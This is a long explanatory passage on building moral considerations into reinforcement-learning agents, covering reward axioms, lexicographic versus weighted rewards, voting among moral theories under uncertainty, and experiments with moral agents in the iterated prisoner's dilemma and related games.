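Independence conflicts with some ideas about fairness. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Ann and Ben need it equally. A theory that judges policies by the prospects of the worst-off person ranks tossing a coin above giving the dose to either of them outright, because the toss gives each a 50% chance of getting it, while the outright choice leaves one of them with no chance. If the reward depends only on who gets the dose, the coin toss is worth the average of the two outright choices, so it can never be better than both.

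Limits on risk can violate independence too, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. Suppose a robot must keep its chance of injuring someone at or below 1 per cent. It can make 5 deliveries with no risk or 10 with a 2 per cent risk, so it must choose the safe plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows its chosen plan or makes 5 safe deliveries. Choosing the risky plan now gives an overall risk of 1 per cent and an average of 7.5 deliveries, so the robot should prefer it.

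Absolute priorities violate continuity. Suppose avoiding a killing always comes before keeping a promise. The best outcome is that nobody dies and the promise is kept, the next best is a broken promise, and the worst is a killing. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the broken promise. No such gamble exists, because any chance of a killing makes a gamble worse than the broken promise, and a gamble with no such chance guarantees the best outcome.

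The fifth axiom is the new one. If t is a first step and h is the history that follows it, the axiom ensures that the utility u of the whole sequence has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor that may depend on the step. The first step can weaken a preference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse it. Equal treatment requires a reversal, because the standard treatment for Ben is better if Ann received it and worse if she did not. Memory solves this problem by letting the reward depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. Memory alone therefore does not help a theory that rejects one of those four.

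Skalse and Abate prove that when several rewards are combined to rank policies, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if it comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. This rules out strict priority orders, putting the worst-off first, and maximizing one reward subject to a minimum for another, except in trivial cases. It also rules out counting how many thresholds a policy meets, which is how the entitlement-satisfaction theory works. Skalse and Abate compare their result to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A designer who puts several moral considerations into one reward therefore combines them in a utilitarian way, even if the considerations themselves are deontological.

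The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because it concerns the ranking of all policies, including those that involve chance. If an agent chooses only between a limited number of guaranteed outcomes, a large enough weight can reproduce a priority order, just as a penalty of 31 prevents every deliberate defection.

Skalse and Abate also consider cautious agents, which might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference by giving less weight to each additional unit. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply this weighting to an agent's total reward across all possible sequences. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which an ordinary reward for the current step does not reflect.

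Other tasks depend on both what an agent does and what it could do. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. For any one known environment, a designer can write a suitable reward by working out which states allow a return, but no single reward works in every environment. A duty never to have other people at one's mercy has the same form, since someone can violate it without harming anyone. Researchers have built specialized learning algorithms for some tasks of this kind, as well as for cautious agents and for agents that keep several rewards separate.

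## How can several moral considerations be combined in one learning agent?

An agent that receives a separate reward for each moral consideration needs a way to choose when the rewards favour different actions. A weighted sum multiplies each reward by a number and adds the results, as in the mixed virtue reward that Tennant and colleagues use in the prisoner's dilemma. With a lexicographic order, the agent compares actions by the most important reward and uses the next one only to break ties. In a vote, each moral theory supports or opposes the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the most support.

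### Turning priorities into weights

When the outcome of every action is certain, a weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic order exactly. Suppose a designer ranks rules in levels and knows that no option breaks more than m rules at any level. The designer can set a penalty of 1 for each violation at the lowest level, m + 1 at the next level, (m + 1)² at the level after that, and so on. The option with the smallest total penalty is then the one the lexicographic order ranks first.

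To see why, take the highest level at which two options differ, and call its penalty (m + 1)ᵏ. The worse option has at least one more violation at this level. At all the lower levels together, the better option can have at most this much in penalties:

m[1 + (m + 1) + … + (m + 1)ᵏ⁻¹] = (m + 1)ᵏ − 1

The better option's total penalty is therefore still lower by at least 1. If m is 9, the weights are 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the total penalty is an ordinary decimal number whose digits are the numbers of violations. The first digit that differs determines which of two such numbers is larger, just as in a lexicographic order.

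The woman on her way to lunch could break up to four promises by staying to help, so her designer needs penalties such as 1 for each broken promise and 5 for leaving an injured person. Staying then scores −4 at worst, while walking on scores −5. The earlier penalties of 3 and 10 failed because four broken promises add up to 12, more than the penalty for leaving. Weights of this kind would also reproduce the level-by-level counting in Drechsler and Plump's program, apart from its separate step for hard rules.

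These weights grow quickly. Ten levels with up to nine violations each need a top penalty of a billion. For an agent that acts many times, m also has to cover the whole series of actions, and discounting can reverse the priority order. At a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 44 steps ahead with a penalty of 100 counts as only 100 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.97. The agent would accept it to avoid a violation with a penalty of 1 now.

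### Weights and risk

The conversion also fails when outcomes are uncertain. With penalties of 1 and 100, a 1 per cent chance of the graver violation carries an expected penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as one certain minor violation. Suppose a delivery robot can block a doorway, which breaks a minor rule, or take a short cut with a 0.5 per cent chance of injuring someone. The short cut scores −0.5 and blocking the doorway scores −1, so the robot takes the short cut. If it instead followed a lexicographic order applied to the expected number of violations, it would block the doorway.

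As with the penalty for defecting, increasing a finite penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never to zero. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) presents a single cost function that approximates a strict hierarchy of driving rules and approaches it in the limit.

The strict order may not be the right choice here. Almost every physical action changes the risk of injury a little, so the lower-ranked rules would hardly ever affect what the robot does.

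### Finding weights for a known environment

According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), some methods for aligning agents with moral values do not guarantee that an agent will respect a moral principle when breaking it earns a much larger reward. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) gives such a guarantee for any environment with finitely many states and actions.

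Their agent receives a vector of rewards, with one number for each value. The number is positive if the action is praiseworthy with respect to that value, negative if blameworthy and zero if neutral. The designer ranks the values. The agent's own goal, such as reaching a destination, counts as a value called achievement, which the designer must not rank first. A policy is ethical if its expected total rewards are lexicographically best, meaning that a lower-ranked value only decides between policies that tie on every higher-ranked value.

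Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that there are always positive weights for which every policy that maximizes the weighted sum is ethical. With two values and a weight of 1 on the lower one, the weight on the top value must exceed a ratio for each rival policy that does worse on the top value. This ratio is the rival's gain on the lower value divided by its loss on the top one. For the robot's short cut it is 1/0.005 = 200, so any weight above 200 makes the robot block the doorway. A finite environment has finitely many policies that never choose actions at random, so one of these ratios is the largest, and a weight above it works against every rival. To add a third value, the designer treats the two already combined as one and repeats the step.

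The result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a single reward cannot reproduce a lexicographic ranking of all policies, because here only the best policy has to match. The paper illustrates the difference with an example that has four actions and ranks value 3 first, then value 1, then value 2.

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Total with weights 10, 1, 100 | Total with equal weights |
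|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 8 |
| **B** | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 7 |
| **C** | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 15 |
| **D** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 10 |

The lexicographic order is C, B, D, A, and the weights 10, 1 and 100 give the same order. With equal weights, C is still first, but B is last instead of second. As with the equal treatment of Ann and Ben, the difference matters only if the agent fails to find the best option.

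To find the weights, the algorithm first computes all the policies that are best for some set of positive weights. It picks the lexicographically best of these, then uses a linear program to find the smallest weights that make this policy score higher than the others, keeping the weight for achievement at 1.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to reach its destination while avoiding pedestrians and bumpy ground. Safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement. For achievement, the car gets 14 for arriving and −1 for every other step. It gets −10 for safety if it hits a pedestrian and −10 for comfort if it drives over a bump. A car that maximized only achievement would average 10 on it but incur penalties for both safety and comfort. With the computed weights, the car learned to avoid both penalties and scored 6 for achievement.

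The paper lists the computed weights as 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. The penalty is therefore 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bump, although safety ranks above comfort. This makes no difference in the simulation, because the best policy avoids both. But if roadworks forced the car to do one or the other, hitting the pedestrian would give it the higher reward. The algorithm looks for small weights because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the designer has to give something up to provide rewards. In software, a larger number takes nothing extra to provide, so the designer could add a requirement that the weights follow the order of the values.

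The computation slows as the number of values grows. In an artificial grid environment with seven cells in each direction, it took 6 seconds on average for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Almost all of this time went into finding the candidate policies. These do not depend on the order of the values, so a designer can change the order and get new weights almost immediately.

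Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) present the approach in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, published in *Artificial Intelligence*. They report that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values, so the guarantee is only as good as the order someone chose.

### When the importance of a value varies

Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the vector of rewards, because separate numbers can represent separate moral reasons, but they object to the fixed order. Saving a drowning child is more important than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner. But most philosophers would say that a promise can matter more than someone's welfare in other situations, such as when the child is only bored and the promise is to drive the friend to hospital. An agent that always ranks welfare above promises would have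 to entertain the child instead of driving the friend.

A designer could respond by dividing welfare into two values, "nobody's life is in danger" and "nobody is bored", and ranking promises between them. Dietrich and List similarly move differences between contexts into the properties themselves. Dividing values works for any reversal the designer foresees, but each division adds a value, and the computing times above rise quickly as values are added.

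*Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) had already described a method that needs no fixed order. It is meant for organizations such as fire departments, which write protocols for difficult situations. An algorithm finds every protocol that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative does better on one value without doing worse on another, and the organization's decision-makers choose among them. If three protocols score (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values, the algorithm discards the first and keeps the other two.

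A protocol recommends actions for every state, so the chosen protocol can favour promises in some states and welfare in others. This partly answers Knoks and Slavkovik, although it was not written as a reply to them. The decision-makers still have to look beyond the overall scores, which do not show which value a protocol favours in each state.

Knoks and Slavkovik also deny that achievement is a moral value. They think it is a matter of self-interest, so an agent that ranks it above any moral value will sometimes act less morally to reach its own goal. Ranking achievement last would remove this objection, and the car in the 2023 experiment already ranks it last. But the general method also allows orders such as safety, then achievement, then comfort.

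### Rewards from different theories

A designer may be unsure which moral theory is correct. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives each theory its own reward function and a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly the agent or its designer believes in the theory. The credences add up to 1.

The obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results, but this requires a common scale. The rewards in Cake or Death shared one, but utilitarian and deontological rewards do not. For example, a utilitarian reward might count the people harmed, while a deontological reward might measure how far the agent caused the harm.

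Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate the difficulty with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Suppose five people are on the main track and the agent has equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology. Doing nothing has a utilitarian reward of −5 and a deontological reward of 0, while flipping the switch has a reward of −1 under both theories. The weighted totals are −2.5 for doing nothing and −1 for flipping the switch, so the agent flips it. If the deontological rewards are multiplied by ten, flipping the switch scores −5.5 and doing nothing still scores −2.5, so the agent does nothing. The rescaling does not change the deontological theory, because its preferences are the same in either unit.

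### Votes among theories

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence but not on the scale of its rewards. They propose two voting methods intended to achieve this.

In Nash voting, each theory has its own learning agent with a fixed budget of votes for each episode. At each step, the agent can vote for or against every action. The program multiplies each agent's votes by its theory's credence, adds them up for each action, and carries out the action with the highest total. The agents learn by competing with one another. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

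The method multiplies the votes by credence after the theories have cast them. If each theory instead received a budget in proportion to its credence, dividing a theory into versions could change the outcome. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of the budget. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, can then cast a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77, and deontology, with 0.4, can cast one of √0.4 ≈ 0.63. If the designer divides deontology into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, they can together cast 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 and outvote utilitarianism, even though nobody's beliefs about the case have changed.

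Variance voting rules out tactical voting. The program takes an action's value according to a theory, subtracts the theory's average value over the available actions, and divides by a measure of how much the theory's values typically vary. It then multiplies the result by the credence in that theory. Changing a theory's unit scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the result stays the same.

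Ecoffet and Lehman compared the methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, with one to ten people on the main track. In the basic version, the theory with the higher credence always won the single Nash vote, however many people were in danger. Each theory had only one decision to influence, so it used its whole voting budget even when it had little at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the theories sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people had some effect on the decisions. Under variance voting, the number of people affected the decision in both versions.

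Another version adds a compromise. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The table gives the values with ten people on the main track. It also gives the variance votes before weighting by credence, calculated as if this were the only choice the agent ever faced.

| Option | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Result at equal credence |
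|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push the man** | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| **Divert the trolley** | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| **Do nothing** | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but both rank it well above their worst option. In the experiments, variance voting often chose it when the credences were similar. Nash voting almost never did, because the voter for the theory with the higher credence could secure that theory's top option. When the voters trained without knowing which theory they would face, Nash voting sometimes chose this compromise.

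Variance voting has a different weakness, which appears when the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that harms a large number of people. This is by far the worst option under both theories, at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Suppose there are ten people on the main track, one on the side track, and a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. If this is the only choice the agent faces, it flips the switch when doomsday is unavailable but does nothing once that option is added. The extra option makes the utilitarian values vary so much that the difference between one death and ten becomes a tiny part of the range. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same kind of change in their experiments.

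The polite guest's choices also depend on what else is on the plate, but that dependence follows from the rule of politeness, whereas this one comes from the arithmetic and neither theory gives a reason for it. Removing doomsday from the options would solve this case, since both theories reject it, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend the solution to more complex cases. They cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that no voting method without chance or a dictator can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options instead, but have not proved it.

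Choosing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, would avoid some of these problems but could be disastrous. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favours shutting down the internet forever. An agent that chooses a theory this way at every step would have a 63 per cent chance of following that theory at least once in 1,000 steps.

Once the variances settle, variance voting is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its typical variation. It is therefore a way of choosing weights, and it has the same weakness under risk as any other weighted sum. The experiments also cover only very simple worlds, with one training run for each variant.

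### Judging a policy in hindsight

Another approach keeps the possible outcomes of a policy separate instead of relying only on their average. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) adapts hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which people imagine looking back on a decision from each of the ways it could turn out. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it chooses the research, it can defend that decision even if the research fails, because the risk was worth taking, whereas if it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives.

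In the formal version, a policy is open to criticism under a theory after a particular outcome if another policy could have led to a better outcome under that theory and was also the better choice under it beforehand. Bad luck alone is therefore not a ground for criticism. The designer ranks the theories, with ties allowed, and a criticism does not count if the criticized policy is better than the alternative under a higher-ranked theory. A policy's non-acceptability is the sum, over all the theories, of the probability that it will be open to a valid criticism under each one. The program chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

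Kolker and colleagues apply this to a case from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it. In the simpler version, his next delivery is two hours away and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour that he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin immediately, the possible outcomes are these:

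| Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Both live** | 0.60 | 0 |
| **Only Hal dies** | 0.15 | −10 |
| **Only Carla dies** | 0.15 | −10 |
| **Both die** | 0.10 | −20 |

Taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5. If Hal waits, he survives with a probability of 0.4² = 0.16, so the expected utility is −8.4. A utilitarian can criticize waiting in the 84 per cent of cases in which Hal dies, but can never criticize taking the insulin, because it has the higher expected utility. Someone who accepts an absolute ban on stealing makes the opposite judgement and criticizes taking the insulin whatever the outcome.

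If the two theories rank equally, waiting scores 0.84 for non-acceptability and taking the insulin scores 1, so Hal should wait. If utilitarianism ranks first, the criticism from the ban no longer counts and he should take the insulin. These scores don't depend on the size of the loss, so waiting would still score 0.84 if each death counted a thousand times as much. Nash voting has a similar problem with stakes.

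The experiments use a longer version with a step every ten minutes, in which Hal may be arrested on the way and can leave money for Carla. One theory covers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. If they rank equally, the program selects a plan in which Hal takes the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. If Hal's welfare ranks first, any chance of saving him justifies the risk to Carla. If Carla's ranks first, he must stay at home. Ranking either theory first reduces the non-acceptability to zero, but only because criticism based on the lower-ranked theory no longer counts.

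The 0.109 seems to reflect Carla's chance of dying, although Kolker and colleagues suggest that it probably comes from cases in which Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway. Under their rule, the theory about Hal's welfare gives no grounds for criticizing the chosen policy, because that policy gives him his best prospects. The criticism therefore has to come from the theory about Carla's welfare, and her chance of dying is about 11 per cent if a death still counts as −10.

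Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raises the non-acceptability to 0.237, but Hal should still take the insulin. The increase of 0.128 equals the probability that he survives two steps and avoids arrest, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8. The ban therefore seems to count against Hal only in the cases where he lives long enough to steal. If the ban allows stealing with adequate compensation, he leaves the larger sum, which has a 70 per cent chance of covering the cost, and the non-acceptability falls to 0.147.

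Kolker and colleagues also keep the agent's practical goals separate from its moral theories, which avoids treating achievement as a moral value. They set a budget for non-moral costs, discard any policy whose expected cost exceeds it, and choose the most acceptable of the rest. Without a budget, an ethical investment program might give money to charity until its owner was bankrupt. The designer has to choose the budget, and one that is too small could exclude every acceptable policy.

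The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, and the program has to compare them across policies. Kolker and colleagues therefore recommend their current algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

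## What do agents with different moral rewards do in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?

For several years, researchers had given learning agents single social preferences, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of rewards based on rival moral theories. The experiment paired one selfish agent and five moral agents in every combination, and both players in each pair learned at the same time.

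### The five moral rewards

A moral agent's reward replaces its points, so the agent has no separate incentive to earn points. In the formulas below, m is the agent's own points in a round and o is the other player's.

| Agent | Reward for one round |
|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | m + o |
| **Deontological** | −5 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| **Equality** | 1 − \|m − o\| / (m + o) |
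| **Kindness** | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| **Mixed** | β × equality reward, plus (1 − β) for cooperating |

The last three represent virtue ethics. The researchers set the penalty and the bonus at 5 because that is close to the highest payoff in any of their games, but they scaled the mixed agent's kindness bonus down to 1 to match the range of the equality reward. The weight β is 0.5 in the main experiment.

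With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, one round can bring these rewards:

| Agent | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Utilitarian** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **Deontological, if the other last cooperated** | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| **Deontological, if the other last defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
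| **Equality** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Kindness** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mixed** | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian, kind and mixed agents earn more reward by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The deontological agent never earns less by cooperating, but it earns more only if the other player has just cooperated. The equality agent does best by matching the other player's move, and it earns as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

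### How the agents learned

Each agent used tabular Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates. With four states and two moves, the table has eight entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted total that follows from making move a in state s. After every round the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the higher of the estimates for the two moves in that state. The learning rate α was 0.01, so each update moved the old estimate 1 per cent of the way towards the new evidence.

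All estimates started at 0. The agents began by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero over 10,000 rounds. The researchers ran each pair 100 times and recorded both agents' moves in the last round of each run.

### Cooperation and exploitation

The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated, regardless of opponent. The selfish agent always defected, so it exploited these four in every run, earning 4 points a round while they earned 1.

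The rewards explain why three of the four agents tolerate being exploited. An exploited utilitarian agent receives 5, but would receive only 4 if it defected too. The kind agent receives its full bonus whether or not the other player exploits it. The mixed agent receives 0.7 when exploited and would receive 0.5 by defecting.

The deontological agent differs in that its rule allows it to defect against a defector. Tit-for-tat obeys the same rule, and a constant defector can exploit it only once. After its opponent defects, the deontological agent's value estimates for both moves stay at exactly 0, so its reward favours neither. It defected in about half of the runs against a program that always defects, but cooperated in every run against the selfish learner, which ended up defecting just as reliably. The reward cannot explain this difference, which presumably comes from how the software breaks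 ties. The 100% cooperation with the selfish learner is therefore weak evidence that a duty of this kind leaves an agent defenceless.

The selfish agent did not find its best policy against tit-for-tat either. It defected in every run, although always cooperating would have earned it more. The results show what these learners did after 10,000 rounds, which may differ from the policies that would maximize their rewards.

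The amount of random exploration also affects the results. In a separate test, each agent played against another of its own type and made random moves in a constant 5 per cent of rounds. Pairs of utilitarian agents ended in each of the four possible outcomes about a quarter of the time. Every outcome gives a utilitarian agent a reward of at least 4, so its estimate for the first move it tries soon rises above the estimate for an untried move, which is still 0. The deontological and kind agents cooperated with their own type under either exploration setting.

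The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kind one. The formula makes defecting against a defector the better move once the weight on equality exceeds 0.625. But in the experiments, which varied the weight in steps of 0.2, the agent protected itself from exploitation only above 0.8, where it acted like a pure equality agent.

### Why equality agents defect

The selfish agent could not exploit the equality agent, which matched its defections in every run. But the equality agent exploited the four cooperative agents in 15% to 20% of runs. When two equality agents played each other, they ended in mutual defection in 50% of runs.

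The researchers attribute this behaviour to slow convergence, meaning that the estimates had not settled by the end of the 10,000 rounds. This explains the exploitation well, because defecting against a reliable cooperator brings the equality agent 0.4 instead of 1. An agent that still defects has not finished learning. Against a utilitarian partner, for example, the equality agent was always defecting in 9 per cent of runs and switching between the two moves in another 11 per cent. When the researchers extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent learned to cooperate fully with the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents.

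Two equality agents both receive the maximum reward of 1 when both defect, and either would drop to 0.4 by cooperating alone. More training gives them no reason to leave mutual defection, so slow convergence is a poor explanation for their behavior. The equality agent's games against tit-for-tat support this reading, because tit-for-tat will settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and half of those runs also ended in mutual defection.

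The equality reward also did a poor job of making payoffs equal. Over all 10,000 rounds, payoffs were more equal in pairs drawn from the four cooperative types than in pairs that included an equality agent.

### The volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt

Greed and fear both push a selfish player towards defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The greed comes from the extra point a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the fear comes from the point a player loses by cooperating with a defector. The same agents also played two games that each remove one of these motives.

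| Agent's points | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| **Stag hunt** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the volunteer's dilemma, also called chicken, someone has to do an unpleasant job and the worst outcome is that nobody does, so the only motive left for defecting is greed. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can hunt a hare alone out of fear that the other won't cooperate, and greed gives them no reason to defect.

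The selfish agent cooperated more in the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the volunteer's dilemma, it reached mutual cooperation with the four cooperative agents in more than 40 per cent of runs and exploited them in about 56 per cent. In the stag hunt, it reached mutual cooperation with them in more than 55 per cent of runs and exploited them in at most 43 per cent. Two selfish agents playing each other never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but both cooperated in 21 per cent of runs in the volunteer's dilemma.

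The stag hunt figure is odd, because defecting against a cooperator in that game earns 4 points, while cooperating earns 5. The selfish agent did learn to cooperate in every run against a program that always cooperates. The early rounds, when the agent's partner moves at random, may explain the figure. Against a random partner, cooperating and defecting both average 3 points in the stag hunt and in the volunteer's dilemma, so early experience favours neither. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting averages 3 points and cooperating only 2.

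The four cooperative agents never exploited anyone in any game. When two equality agents played each other, both still defected in 40 per cent of runs in the volunteer's dilemma and 48 per cent in the stag hunt. Mutual defection in the volunteer's dilemma gives them 1 point each when they could have had 4, yet it also gives them the maximum moral reward.

### Choosing partners in a mixed population

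An agent stuck with an exploiter can do little about it, but people can often walk away. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put 16 agents together and let them choose whom to play. They kept the selfish agent and four of the moral ones, leaving out the mixed agent, and added four anti-social agents with reversed rewards:

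- The anti-utilitarian agent tries to make the combined points as low as possible.
- The malicious agent earns 5 for defecting against a player who last cooperated.
- The inequality agent is rewarded for unequal payoffs.
- The aggressive agent earns 5 for every defection.

Each of the nine populations contained eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type. In every episode, each agent saw the latest moves of the other 15, picked a partner and played one round. Those moves can form 32,768 combinations, so the agents used small neural networks instead of the table of estimates. The payoffs were also harsher, with 0 for being exploited and 1 each for mutual defection. Each population had 20 training runs of 30,000 episodes.

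There was reason to expect partner choice to help, because Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi had found in 2020 that it could make a population of purely selfish agents cooperate. Such agents prefer to play with cooperators, so they have to look cooperative themselves. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) have since proved, in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, that partner choice promotes cooperation among self-interested learners under some simple selection rules.

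The deontological agents, however, mostly chose uncooperative partners, namely anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, who then exploited them. The deontological reward penalizes defecting against someone who has just cooperated, so choosing a partner who has just defected removes the risk of a penalty. The deontological agents could have defected against these partners without penalty, but they almost always cooperated. They generally earned the fewest points of all the types, though their moral reward was often high.

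This choice of partners also reduced cooperation across the population. About 60 per cent of moves were cooperative in the population with a deontological majority, compared with about 70 per cent in those with a utilitarian or kind majority. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially many points in that first population, where the deontological agents kept choosing them as partners. Tennant and colleagues warn that a narrowly defined norm can lead agents to sabotage themselves in this way.

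The equality agents never learned to cooperate fully. The researchers attribute this to the structure of the game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give the players equal payoffs, rather than to slow convergence. A selfish agent defected most of the time in almost every population, but it cooperated most when the majority were equality agents, nearly 40 per cent of the time. Among utilitarian agents, its cooperation fell to 10 per cent in the second half of training. This may be because an equality agent gains by matching its partner, so it tends to defect against a defector, whereas a utilitarian agent cooperates regardless.

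Cooperation in a population is not by itself a sign of moral rewards. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that pairs of selfish learners using gradient ascent on their payoffs end up in mutual defection, but that a population of them can avoid this if some learn faster than others.

### Unequal players and private payoffs

The players in these experiments face identical payoffs, which makes equality easy to define. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reward for equality can go wrong when the players differ, as they would if one of two prisoners had an earlier conviction that added five years to any sentence.

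| First prisoner | Second prisoner | Years for the first | Years for the second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 | 7 | 5 |

If both cooperate, the second prisoner can shrink the gap from five years to two by betraying the first. An agent rewarded for equal outcomes would therefore learn to defect against a cooperator. Demir and colleagues instead score each player on a scale from that player's worst result to their best. Both prisoners then score 0.67 if they cooperate, but if one betrays the other, the betrayer scores 1 and the betrayed prisoner scores 0. In larger simulated games with unequal players, agents with this corrected reward learned to cooperate faster than agents with the original one.

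The utilitarian and equality formulas also require an agent to know the other player's points. A simulation can supply them, but a driverless car has no access to the reward function of a car from another manufacturer. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward, then applies the model to what it sees happening to the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

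They tested the method in three games that are more complex than the prisoner's dilemma. In one, five agents are locked in a room. If three of them pull a lever, losing 1 each, the other two can leave and earn 10 each, for a total of 17. Ordinary selfish learners never pull the lever and earn nothing. The best agents with estimated rewards reached the maximum, as did agents that could see the true rewards, although the same agents pulled the lever every time.

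In another game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which brings the cleaner no reward. Agents that valued the others' true rewards, much as the utilitarian agent does, harvested about 1,530 apples. But the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that used estimated rewards and disliked inequality harvested about 12 per cent less and shared both the apples and the work almost equally. Using true rewards worked better than using estimated ones in the third game, where agents must leave enough apples for a patch to regrow.

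An agent can recover another's reward this way only if both value the same things equally. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, the estimates no longer matched the true rewards. The agents still shared the apples more evenly than agents that saw the true values. The kindness and deontological rewards avoid this problem because they depend only on moves that anyone can observe.

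### A thin version of Kant

The 2023 paper cites Immanuel Kant for its deontological agent, but takes the agent's rule from research on conditional cooperation, a social norm economists have studied in human groups. Kant's test asks people to act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that they could will as a universal law, whereas the agent does not test any principle. Kant also did not think that duties lapse when other people behave badly, and notoriously held that one may not lie even to a murderer. The agent's duty to cooperate lapses after a single defection by the other player, even one made by mistake.

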